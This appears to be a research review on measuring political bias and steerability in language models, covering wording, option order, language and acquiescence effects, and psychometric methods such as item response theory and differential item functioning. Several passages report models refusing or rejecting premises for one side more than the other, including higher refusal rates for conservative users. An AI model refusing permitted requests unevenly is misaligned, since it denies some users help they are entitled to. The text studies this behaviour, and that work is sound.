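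Abboud and colleagues compared seven open models' answers about countries in conflict or political tension with their answers about two kinds of control: real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and fictional ones. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 5,600 pairs of answers for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, giving each pair a total from 0 (identical treatment) to 15. All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by between 0.50 points (Gemma-4-31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B).

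Much of the raw score has nothing to do with countries. When the researchers reworded only the opening line and kept the same countries, the two answers still differed by 2.54 points on average. Swapping the countries in the same scenarios gave a difference of 3.78 points, so about two thirds of the apparent bias would have appeared without the swap. For countries in conflict or tension, the swap added 1.24 points to the effect of rewording, compared with 0.57 in control scenarios. Phan and colleagues' scores have no such baseline, so some of the slant they report could be ordinary variation between two long answers.

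### Rejected premises and one-sided refusals

Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of the conflict and tension pairs, for instance by objecting that the events never happened. The larger Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2% of these pairs, and the other five models in at most 2.8%. Leaving out every pair with a rejected premise lowers the 122B model's score from 4.96 to 3.27, not far above its control score of 2.85.

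A model that has accurate information about how two countries behave may classify one version of a scenario as plausible and the swapped version as false. It then corrects the false one. This treatment is uneven, but it doesn't have to come from favouring a country. Abboud and colleagues call this the accuracy channel.

Two more experiments support this explanation. Telling the models to assume the stated facts were accurate lowered the scores of both Qwen models and MiniMax-M2.7 by between 0.43 and 1.08 points. Moving the scenarios to 2023, a year the models' training data covers, raised the scores of Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.7. Across all the models and both changes, the score closely followed the number of one-sided rejections (correlation 0.90). The researchers didn't measure how plausible people found each version, so the explanation hasn't been tested directly.

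GPT-OSS-120B refused 21% of the time but was the most even-handed model, because it usually refused both versions. The Qwen models were much less even-handed in scenarios involving China than in others. No other model showed nearly as large a difference, not even MiniMax-M2.7, which is also Chinese, so the difference could come from safety rules specific to Qwen's developer.

The grader can introduce a preference of its own. When it saw a difference in treatment, it usually judged that the models favoured Ukraine over Russia and South Korea over North Korea. In a subset of pairs, it judged that North Korea came out ahead 16% of the time when it could see the countries' names and 35% when it couldn't. For China against the United States, China's share rose from 21% to a nearly even 46%. Hiding the names also removes context that a fair grader might use, so the change isn't all grader bias.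 But Aurelia came out ahead of Ferrum 76% of the time, even though both countries are fictional and no model can have learned about their politics.

### Does training for honesty and harmlessness produce a left lean?

Hagendorff argues that alignment training must make models lean left. If so, uneven help could be a side effect of goals that have nothing to do with party. He adds that developers leave out values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. To support the part of his argument about honesty, he notes that rejecting the scientific consensus on topics like climate change is more common on the far right, and he cites research in which training models to be more truthful moved them left. On this view, trying to remove the lean works against alignment.

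The evidence that the lean appears mostly during instruction tuning fits this account. But Hagendorff's "must" is too strong. If the lean arises because developers leave out conservative values, they could include them. Anthropic already does to some extent. One of the character traits it has used in training is respect for "the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Grok 4.3's policy choices fell right of centre, and Qwen3-14B moved toward the centre while becoming more helpful. Hagendorff could reply that such models are less honest or less harmless, and Phan and colleagues' measures of slant and helpfulness don't rule that out. But that reply would need evidence, because counting any model that doesn't lean left as badly aligned would make the claim true by definition.

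The honesty argument also applies to only some political questions. Accepting that people are warming the climate doesn't determine how high a carbon tax should be, and many disputes about abortion or guns are mainly about values.

A model with left-wing opinions can still write a good conservative essay without lying, as a debating coach might. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why models give left-leaning answers than of why they would help one side less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trains to be honest and harmless, leaned left on questionnaires but still scored 94% for even-handedness, although its system prompt asked it to be even-handed.

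### Which comparisons would isolate a preference?

The cleanest test changes only the party. A researcher could invent a senator who failed to declare a donation, ask for the strongest possible defence, and make the senator a Democrat in one prompt and a Republican in the other. Setting the story in the future and telling the model to accept the facts would make it less likely to object to the premise. A version with no party would show whether one side got extra help or the other got less, and a reworded version would show how much two answers differ by chance. The grader shouldn't see the party names.

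Swapping the party named in an otherwise identical request would detect favouritism toward a party, but a model could prefer left-wing policies regardless of who proposes them. Requests for different policies can't be identical, so researchers could instead vary factual support and harm separately from politics. People from both parties could rate a large set of requests on how well the evidence supports them and how much harm they might do. Researchers would then compare left-wing and right-wing requests with similar ratings, including weakly supported and harmful requests from both sides. If honesty explains the unevenness, poorly supported requests should get less help whichever side they come from. If a political preference explains it, one side should get less help even when the ratings match.

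It would also help to use a two-stage statistical model to analyse refusals separately from the quality of the answers. A safety rule about race or religion might produce one-sided refusals only on those topics, much like GPT-5.5's reluctance to write right-wing slants on race and identity. A general left-wing preference should also produce weaker right-wing essays on taxes and energy, where a model has little reason to refuse.

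## How much of the shift comes from wording, answer format and language?

A change of vocabulary can move a model's answers about as far as telling it the asker's politics, and the order of the options, the instructions and the language matter too. If one of these effects is the same in the baseline and both steered conditions, subtracting the baseline removes it, so not every measured shift is an artifact. The effect can create a false asymmetry if steering changes it, or if the baseline and steered answers come from different questions.

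### Loaded words

*Framing the Narrative* tests political wording with POLI-SHIFT, a dataset covering ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ only in their contested terms. In one version, the UK should give military aid to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other version replaces these terms with "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

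Ten models answered each version five times on a five-point agreement scale and five times in a short text. Three of the models also rated the stance of every text. All ten models' answers shifted toward the side whose vocabulary the question used, by 0.74 points on average. The shift was largest for Gaza (1.10) and smallest for immigration (0.28), and hardly differed between countries.

Changing the terms sometimes reversed a model's position, moving its answer from one side of neutral to the other. This happened in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. But the closed models' rates varied widely. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs, close to the open-weight average of 24.0%, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in at most 0.9%. The rates for free text also depended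 on the grader, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models across the three graders.

The two versions of a question aren't quite equivalent. Someone who accepts that an invasion was unprovoked has more reason to support the victim, so a model that changes its answer may be responding to a claim in the wording. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the result as sensitivity to politically loaded language.

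### Noise or political signal?

Models' answers also vary for reasons unrelated to politics. When the researchers repeated the same multiple-choice question five times, Qwen 3.6 27B gave answers on both sides of neutral for 10.9% of the questions with contested terms, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did so for 8.7%. The other eight models each did so for less than 5%.

Random noise should reverse answers equally often in either direction, whereas a political signal should mostly reverse them toward the side whose terms appear in the question. In free text, 7.2% of the 1,150 pairs reversed in the expected direction and 0.3% in the opposite one. If noise is equally likely to reverse answers either way, it explains only about 0.3 of the 7.2 percentage points.

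Averaging over many neutral rewordings removes most of the noise from wording, but not a slant that every wording shares. For example, if a researcher writes "illegal immigrants" in all the right-wing prompts and "undocumented migrants" in all the left-wing ones, the measured shift combines the effect of the persona with the effect of the vocabulary.

Changing the vocabulary can shift answers about as much as changing the user's stated ideology. For the eight models with usable results on both, changing the vocabulary moved multiple-choice answers by 1.02 points on average, and changing the stated ideology from conservative to liberal moved them by 1.04. The comparison is only approximate because the questions were different.

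Noise also inflates displacement. Displacement is a distance and can't be negative, so random changes in a model's answers add to it even when they have no overall political direction. Noise may account for part of the 3.9-point shift that Bućan and colleagues found with a neutral persona.

### Loaded premises and user biographies

Premises had a larger effect than contested terms, averaging 1.14 points. In free text, the effect reached 2.21 points for Mistral Large. Some of this effect arises because a model that explains what the user asked about will seem to support the side the question came from. For example, one prompt asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart asks how immigration depresses wages.

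The multiple-choice version has a different flaw. It asks whether the model agrees that immigrants pay in more than they receive, and separately whether it agrees that immigration takes jobs from American workers. Both could be true. The researchers reverse the score for the second kind of statement, so with agreement (A) running from 1 to 5:

premise effect = A(pro) − (6 − A(anti)) = A(pro) + A(anti) − 6

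For the open-weight models, the premise effect is 4.29 + 2.47 − 6 = 0.76, which is twice the amount by which average agreement exceeds the neutral point of 3. A model that mildly agreed with every statement would therefore show a large premise effect even if its positions stayed the same.

In 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, the open-weight models on average agreed with both sets of statements, and these cases accounted for 38.0% of the total effect. The other 62.0% still doesn't establish a change of view, because the models never answered the same question under two different premises.

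User biographies avoid this problem because the question stays the same. The researchers placed a short self-description before each survey question, varying the user's race, gender, age, education and stated ideology. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than any other trait. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Claude refused conservative users more often on the first attempt (25.5% against 16.2% for liberal users), but the gap barely changed when the comparison included only questions it answered for both.

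Six of the eight models shifted their answers more for liberal users than for conservative ones, relative to their answers for an ideologically neutral user. The average shift was 0.63 points for liberal users and 0.41 for conservative users. Törnberg and Schimmel instead found much larger shifts for conservative users. The baseline may explain some of the difference, because they measured from a question that didn't say who was asking. If a neutral user pulls a left-leaning model toward the centre, measuring from there makes the leftward shift look larger and the rightward shift smaller.

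The baseline also weakens the evidence for the study's other asymmetry, a shift of 0.74 points toward the "pro" side (the side liberal users also favoured) but 0.23 points toward the "anti" side. The researchers suggest that a signal's effect may depend on whether it agrees with the model's starting position. But the baseline questions came from national election surveys, while the slanted ones were new. If the new questions drew answers about 0.25 points more "pro" regardless of their slant, the same figures would result from slants that shifted answers equally, by about 0.49 points in each direction.

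### Option order and scale labels

The order of the options matters even when no words change. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026, *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*) used policy choices that real adults had made in Chile, France and Brazil. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families a person's age and sex, and usually the person's position on a left-right scale. They then asked which of two proposals, A or B, that person would choose.

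Swapping the two proposals changed between 12.3% and 31.2% of the choices. The models always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling can't explain this. For comparison, choosing at random would change half the choices, and always picking A would change all of them. In France and Brazil, Gemma and Qwen favoured A, and Ministral favoured B.

These figures describe choices between two proposals and may not apply to a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Still, if the right-wing proposal is always A, a model that tends to choose A will look more right-wing than it is. This tendency could also distort the measured effect of steering, because position may affect fewer choices under a detailed persona than under a vague one. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the answers removes the advantage of either position.

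Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also tested the effect of labeling the political scale, using only Qwen3-32B. The original prompts gave the person's political position as a bare number. Adding a note that the lowest number meant the extreme left and the highest the extreme right changed 28.1% of the choices in Chile, 22.4% in Brazil and 20.5% in France.

In Chile, the labels even reversed the political pattern. Without them, the differences between simulated left-wingers and right-wingers ran roughly opposite to the differences between real ones (correlation −0.44 with the proposals in their original order). With the labels, the correlation was 0.41. The unlabelled results alone might suggest that the model resisted its political persona, when it may have confused the two ends of the scale. Even with the labels, the model wasn't a good stand-in for people. Its choices matched those of the real individuals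 only 3 to 4 percentage points more often than without them.

### Instructions, symbols and free text

Such effects are hard to compare when each study changes one thing, but Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, changed several at once. They gave 13 small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, two personality questionnaires and five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the answer symbols (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). Combined with the five personas, these make 3,125 prompts for every item.

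On the larger questionnaire, answers to two equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by an average of 0.50 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the answer symbols had more effect than rewording the persona or the item. For many items, these four changes, which should make no difference, explained more of the variation in answers than the personas did.

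The problem is probably smaller for strong political personas. Schwager and colleagues used everyday characters, such as a DIY enthusiast who likes yoga and late-night coding, whose descriptions say little about many personality traits. In the tests by Bućan and colleagues, radical political personas explained about 90% of the variation in scores. But political studies often check their results by paraphrasing the questions, and this evidence suggests they should also vary the instructions and answer symbols.

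Asking a different kind of question can change how models rank. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models to rate statements about their own behaviour and to choose what they would do in short scenarios. Both formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, such as refusing too often, but the resulting rankings of the 25 models were unrelated (average correlation −0.07).

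The formats agree better on politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of neutral in 70.6% of comparable cases. In the rest, the format affected which side a model seemed to take, but this doesn't show that forced choice creates the left lean.

### Changing the language

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. The table shows the models' economic scores on a scale from −10 (far left) to 10 (far right).

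| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

Every model stayed left of centre on economics, but their order changed. Of the ten pairs among the five models, four or five swapped places when the researchers switched from English to another language, depending on the language and the axis. The reordering was less chaotic than these counts suggest. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four swaps came from Mistral Large, which moved from least to most left-wing. The three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of each other in English, so their order there means little.

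The official translations don't seem to be the main cause of the shifts. Of the 13 clearest shifts, 12 stayed clear and kept their direction with independent machine translations. But the wording within each language mattered. When the researchers reworded the questionnaires by translating them into German and back, GPT-3.5's rightward shift of 2.1 points in Spanish disappeared. In English, the reworded version placed four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points further right, as large as many of the differences between languages. Results on a second political quiz also varied by language, but the shifts often affected other models or went the other way.

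Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested only five models, three languages and two questionnaires. They didn't run a full statistical test of measurement invariance, which checks whether a questionnaire relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every condition. They don't claim to have separated the effect of language from the effect of wording, or to have found that models hold different beliefs in different languages. They also cite a 2026 study by Weeber and colleagues that found very few differences between five Western European languages on 239 voting-advice statements.

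Language doesn't seem to shift baseline and steered answers by the same amount. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist and libertarian. Qwen-2.5 had shown no clear difference between languages without a persona, but it did with four of the five identities. Mistral Large showed clear differences only without a persona. So subtracting the baseline doesn't remove the effect of language, and an asymmetry found in English may not hold in Spanish.

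### Changing the questionnaire

Faulborn and colleagues compared the Political Compass with political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used 11 older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Falcon and Llama 2 models. The rank correlation between the two questionnaires (Kendall's tau) was 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. Barring ties, the model that was further left on one questionnaire was further right on the other in about 15% of pairs on economics and 20% on culture.

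One pair of answers from GPT-3.5 suggests why. It agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The scoring counts the first answer as right-wing and the second as left-wing, though many people would accept both statements. A model's position therefore depends partly on which statements the questionnaire includes. Barmettler, for example, had to leave out eight of the Swiss questionnaire's 75 questions because of their format, including fiscal questions of the kind on which left and right often differ most.

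The sentence that introduces a statement can also affect the answer. The base version of Llama 2 7B came out moderately left-wing when Faulborn and colleagues asked it to "give your opinion" on statements, but strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". Instruction-tuned models other than GPT-3.5 were steadier, and none of the ten introductions moved any tuned model clearly to the right. This sensitivity is a concern particularly for base models, whose answers were often of poor quality.

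### Agreement with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, distorts a political score when a questionnaire contains more statements from one side than the other.

Take a test with 20 items, 14 with right-wing wording and 6 with left-wing wording. Each answer scores from −2 to 2, and higher scores are further right. Suppose a model starts to agree more with everything, by 0.5 points per item, while its political views stay the same. Its score rises by 0.5 on the 14 right-worded items and falls by 0.5 on the 6 left-worded ones:

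change in mean score = (14 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.2 points to the right

Now suppose that a conservative persona and a progressive persona each change the model's expressed views by exactly 0.6 points, but that playing a persona also changes how readily the model agrees. The numbers in this table are hypothetical:

| Extra agreement, conservative persona | Extra agreement, progressive persona | Measured shift right | Measured shift left |
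|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If only the conservative persona raises agreement, the model looks a third more steerable to the right than to the left. If both personas raise it equally, the model looks twice as steerable to the right as to the left, because extra agreement always moves the score to the right on this test. That increases the rightward shift and reduces the leftward one. In the last row, the progressive persona makes the model disagree more, so the false asymmetry disappears, but both shifts are too large.

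The Political Compass is unbalanced in the same direction. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that a respondent who tends to agree mildly would score about 0.26 points to the right on their scale from −2 to 2. This is consistent with a test in which agreeing counts as right-wing for about 39 statements and left-wing for about 23.

Acquiescence could exaggerate an asymmetry on the Compass, but it can't produce shifts as large as DeepSeek-R1's by itself. With the numbers above, even going from strongly disagreeing to strongly agreeing with every statement would move the score by only about 1.03 points. In their experiment, a conservative asker moved DeepSeek-R1 by 1.99 points. GPT-4o moved by 0.62, and for acquiescence alone to cause that, agreement would have to rise by 2.4 points on every item.

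It is also unclear whether models tend to agree with statements. Törnberg and Schimmel report that they do. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which models lacked the human tendency to agree but reacted to changes in wording that don't affect people. Tending to reject Compass statements would make a model look more left-wing, but mildly rejecting every statement would score only −0.26, far short of GPT-4o's baseline of −1.12.

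Since the habit may vary with the model, the language and the persona, researchers need to measure it in each condition they compare. They can do this with reversed statements like those of Faulborn and colleagues. Using equal numbers of left-worded and right-worded items also cancels the habit's effect on the average score, provided it affects all items equally. If a persona makes the model agree more with only some kinds of statement, such as the most strongly worded ones, balancing the items isn't enough, and researchers need formal tests that check each item for faults.

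## How do psychometric tests separate a real difference from a faulty question?

Psychometric tests compare the answers of respondents who have the same position on the trait being measured, such as a left-right scale. If two groups with the same position answer one question differently, the question works differently in the two groups, and the gap isn't evidence of a political difference. Psychologists developed these methods for exams and health questionnaires, usually to compare groups such as men and women. The methods can also compare experimental conditions, so a model's baseline answers can form one group and its steered answers another. However, researchers have to estimate the trait from the same questions they suspect of being faulty.

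### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory describes how the chance of an answer depends on both the respondent and the question. Its two-parameter model says that

P(right-wing answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

or, in log-odds,

log-odds of the right-wing answer = a(θ − b)

As before, θ is the latent position and b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which the right-wing answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The word "difficulty" comes from exams, where harder questions take more ability to get right. "Taxes are a bit too high" would have a low difficulty, because many moderates agree with it, and "The state should abolish income tax" would have a high one.

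An item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates people on either side of its difficulty. A respondent one unit to the right of the difficulty gives the right-wing answer 62% of the time if a is 0.5, 73% if it is 1 and 88% if it is 2. A simpler version, the Rasch model, assumes that every item has the same discrimination. The number of right-wing answers a respondent gives then holds all the information about their position, regardless of which items they gave those answers to.

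Researchers can estimate a question's difficulty and discrimination only if the answers vary. Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, fitted the model to an exam taken by 45 students and had to drop five of its 22 questions because every student had given the same answer. Another question had an estimated difficulty of −45 and a discrimination of only 0.06. When a question barely separates respondents, its estimated difficulty can be almost anything. A language model that gives the same answer on every run also leaves researchers without the variation they need.

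### How five sound questions produce a false asymmetry

For example, a questionnaire might have five items, each with a discrimination of 1, and difficulties of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. From a starting position of −1, a push to the right moves a model one unit to 0, and an equally strong push to the left moves it one unit to −2. The table shows how often the model gives the right-wing answer to each item.

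| Model's position | b = −1 | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | Expected number of right-wing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (pushed left) | 27% | 18% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 0.69 |
| −1 (baseline) | 50% | 38% | 27% | 18% | 12% | 1.45 |
| 0 (pushed right) | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 2.50 |

The rightward push adds 1.05 right-wing answers and the leftward push removes 0.75, so the model looks 40% more steerable to the right. This difference comes from the choice of questions. Their difficulties are centred on 0 while the model starts at −1, so a push to the left soon takes it to a point where it gives almost no right-wing answers. If the difficulties were −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, centred on the model's starting point, each push would change the count by 1.05.

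Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, examined this error in psychology experiments, where raw totals can make a treatment seem to work better in one group than another. Morse and Johanson found that it also occurs with questions that have several answer categories. Under some conditions, raw scores produced too many of these false findings, and rescaling the scores with an item response model reduced the problem.

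Estimating θ therefore handles an off-centre questionnaire better than counting answers does. But estimates from different conditions are comparable only if steering the model doesn't change the items' difficulty or discrimination.

### What has to stay the same?

That requirement is called measurement invariance. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gives the standard definition, which he credits to Mellenbergh:

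F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

F is the probability distribution of the answers x, w is the latent trait and v is whatever distinguishes the groups. The equation means that once we know a respondent's position on the trait, knowing their group doesn't help us predict their answers. The groups can still differ widely in their positions.

Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, point out that the groups can be different interventions or the same respondents at different times, so they can also be one model before and after steering. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Meredith's definition to comparisons between people and language models.

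In practice, researchers test for invariance in steps. They usually do this with factor analysis, which treats each item score as a straight-line function of the trait:

item score = intercept + loading × trait + error

The loading corresponds to the item's discrimination, or how strongly its score depends on the trait. The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero, so it depends on how easy the item is to endorse. Each level of invariance adds one requirement to those of the previous level.

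| Level | What must be equal in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of traits, and which items measure each one | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric (or weak) | The loadings | How much positions vary, and how they relate to other traits |
| Scalar (or strong) | The intercepts | Average positions on the trait |
| Strict | The amount of error in each item | Average positions, with equally precise scores in every group |

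A study of asymmetric steerability compares how far a model's average position moves in two directions, so it needs at least scalar invariance. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job stress across countries, treats scalar invariance as a precondition for comparing average positions on the trait. Metric invariance isn't enough, because a conservative persona could make every item easier to endorse, and so move the average, without changing the loadings (how strongly each item depends on the trait).

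Meredith, like Wu and colleagues, goes further and argues that fair comparison requires strict invariance, because without it two people with the same position can have different chances of getting a particular score. Most research doesn't test for it. In a review of applied psychology cited by Wu and colleagues, 99% of studies had tested the loadings but only 12% had tested the intercepts, which matter most for comparing averages.

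To test each level, researchers fit a model that forces the relevant numbers to be equal and check whether it fits clearly worse than one that lets them differ. The traditional check is a chi-squared test. Its statistic grows in proportion to the number of respondents, so with a large enough sample the test will reject invariance over a trivial difference. This is a serious problem with language models, because it is easy to run a questionnaire another thousand times. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at fit indices as well. Under one rule they adopt, researchers accept invariance if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.01.

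### Differential item functioning

A failed invariance test shows that something in the questionnaire changed. To find out which item, researchers look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when groups with the same latent position answer an item differently. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* gives the example of a question about carrying heavy objects, which men and women with equal physical functioning might answer differently. If they do, the question partly measures something else, perhaps strength.

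Men and women might also answer differently because their physical functioning really does differ. Psychometricians call this real difference *impact*. In their review of the methods, *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) treat separating impact from DIF as the field's central problem. In a steering experiment, impact is the change researchers want to measure, and DIF is the part of the change in answers that comes from the questions.

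DIF comes in two forms. If δ is the change in an item's intercept between two groups and γ is the change in its discrimination, then for two respondents at the same position θ

difference in log-odds = δ + γθ

If γ is zero, the gap is the same at every position, and the DIF is uniform. Otherwise, the gap depends on the position, and the DIF is non-uniform. Suppose an item with a difficulty of 0 has a discrimination of 1 at baseline and 2 under a persona. The chance of a right-wing answer then rises from 73% to 88% for a respondent at position 1 and falls from 27% to 12% for one at −1. These changes can cancel in an average, so a test for only a constant gap may miss them.

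### Three tests for a faulty item

The **Mantel-Haenszel test** needs no model of the trait. Researchers sort respondents by their total score and then, among those with the same score, compare how often each group gives the right-wing answer to the item under test. With baseline and steered runs as the two groups, each score level has four counts: baseline runs with a right-wing answer (A) and a left-wing answer (B), and steered runs with a right-wing answer (C) and a left-wing answer (D). T is the total of all four. The test combines the score levels into one odds ratio:

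α = sum of (A × D / T) / sum of (B × C / T)

If α is 1, matched runs answer the item alike. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, converts α to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

Δ = −2.35 × ln(α)

A positive Δ means that steering made the right-wing answer easier to give, beyond any change in the total score. The size falls into one of three classes, which Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, set out in full:

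- **A, negligible:** Δ is smaller than 1 in either direction, or not significantly different from zero.
- **B, moderate:** Δ is at least 1 and significantly different from zero, but doesn't meet both conditions for class C.
- **C, large:** Δ is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, convert these limits into probabilities. If respondents in one group have a 50% chance of giving an answer, matched respondents in the other group have a chance of just under 40% when Δ is 1 and about 35% when Δ is 1.5. The test is simple and works well for uniform DIF, but it can miss non-uniform DIF because it averages over score levels.

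**Logistic regression** can detect both kinds. It predicts the log-odds of the right-wing answer from the matching score S and the group G, which is 0 for baseline runs and 1 for steered ones:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G)

Researchers fit three versions of the model. The first uses only the score, the second adds the group, and the third also adds the interaction S × G. If adding the group improves the prediction, the item has uniform DIF, because runs with the same score answer it differently depending on the condition. If adding the interaction improves the prediction further, the gap between conditions changes with the score, and the DIF is non-uniform.

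There is less agreement on how large an effect has to be to matter. One common measure is β₂ multiplied by 2.35, which puts uniform DIF on the same scale as Δ. Another is the increase in R², the share of variation that the model explains. Cichrová and colleagues describe two sets of cut-offs for this increase. Under the first, any increase below 0.13 is negligible. Under the second, any increase of 0.07 or more is large, so an increase of 0.10 could be classified as negligible or large depending on the set used. They found that several popular measures classified the same DIF inconsistently, and they propose revised cut-offs.

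The third method, a **likelihood-ratio test**, compares two item response models. One gives the item the same difficulty and discrimination in both groups, and the other lets them differ. The statistic is

LR = 2 × (log-likelihood of the free model − log-likelihood of the equal model)

If the item works the same way in both groups, the likelihood-ratio statistic has a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 when the free model has one extra parameter, or 5.99 when it has two.

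This test has the advantage of matching respondents on their estimated position. The other two methods usually match them on total score, which Wallin and Huang warn is only a stand-in for position. The total score fully captures a respondent's position under the Rasch model, but it doesn't when items differ in discrimination, and sound items can then seem to have DIF. However, the likelihood-ratio test relies on its model of the answers being roughly right.

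### Finding an altered item

In the five-item example, the rightward push could be a persona whose description happens to mention the policy in the third question. The persona still moves the model from −1 to 0, but it also lowers the third question's difficulty from 0 to −1.

| Item | Right-wing answers at baseline | Right-wing answers after the push | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 1 |
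| 2 | 38% | 62% | 1 |
| 3 (altered) | 27% | 73% | 2 |
| 4 | 18% | 38% | 1 |
| 5 | 12% | 27% | 1 |

The expected number of right-wing answers now rises by 1.28 after the rightward push and falls by 0.75 after the leftward push. Of the 0.53 difference, 0.30 comes from the off-centre questions and 0.23 from the altered item. Switching to log-odds removes only the part from the off-centre questions. The average change in log-odds is 1.2 to the right and 1 to the left, so the model still looks easier to push right even though its position moved equally far in both directions.

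To run the Mantel-Haenszel test, a researcher has the model fill in the questionnaire many times in each condition and groups the runs by total score. Runs that score 0 or 5 drop out, because they all give the same answer to every item. The expected results for item 3 are:

| Total right-wing answers | Item 3 at baseline | Item 3 after the push | Odds after the push ÷ odds at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
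| 1 | 16% | 34% | 2.72 |
| 2 | 37% | 62% | 2.72 |
| 3 | 63% | 82% | 2.72 |
| 4 | 84% | 94% | 2.72 |

If item 3 had not been altered, the two percentage columns would be identical even though the model had moved a full unit to the right, because a real move changes only how many runs fall in each row. The differences within rows come from the altered item. Here α is 1/2.72, or 0.37, and Δ is 2.35, well above the threshold for a large effect.

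The item's class still depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs per condition, the standard error of Δ would be about 0.28, which puts the item clearly in class C. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error would be about 0.88, and an estimate of 2.35 would be significantly above 0 but not significantly above 1, so the item would fall into class B. A likelihood-ratio test with 100 runs per condition would also detect the change, with a statistic of about 8 against a threshold of 3.84.

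The researcher has to keep item 3 in the total score while testing it. Some procedures match runs on their scores from the other items only, but that wouldn't work here because every run in a condition comes from the same latent position. Runs within a condition differ only by chance, so matching on the other four answers wouldn't remove the effect of the move, and even a sound item would show a Δ of 2.35.

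The altered item also affects the tests of the other four, because it raises the totals of the steered runs. A steered run with two right-wing answers is more likely than a baseline run to have given one of them on item 3, so it tends to have fewer on the other items. The four sound items therefore have Δ values between about −0.6 and −0.7, as if the persona had made them slightly harder. All four fall into class A, but with enough runs the differences would be statistically significant. If the researcher drops item 3 from the total and tests the others again, their Δ values become zero.

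### Which items can set the scale?

In purification, researchers drop suspect items from the matching score and repeat the tests. The remaining items serve as anchors, which researchers assume work identically in all conditions and use to put the conditions on one scale. In the example, any of the four sound items could serve as an anchor. Each changes by 1 in log-odds, so the model moved by one unit, and the extra unit on item 3 is DIF.

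Using item 3 as the anchor means assuming that it didn't change. The model must then have moved two units, and the persona must have made the other four items one unit harder. This account fits the answers exactly as well as the true one, but it doubles the apparent rightward shift and identifies the four sound items as faulty and the only faulty item as sound. Wallin and Huang give a similar example with two faulty items out of five, where anchoring on one of the faulty items makes all three sound ones look biased.

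Purification can go wrong in the same way, because each round uses the current anchors to choose the next ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* of masking, where faulty items hide one another, and swamping, where they make sound items look faulty. Wallin and Huang add that the procedure may settle on a set of anchors that still includes faulty items.

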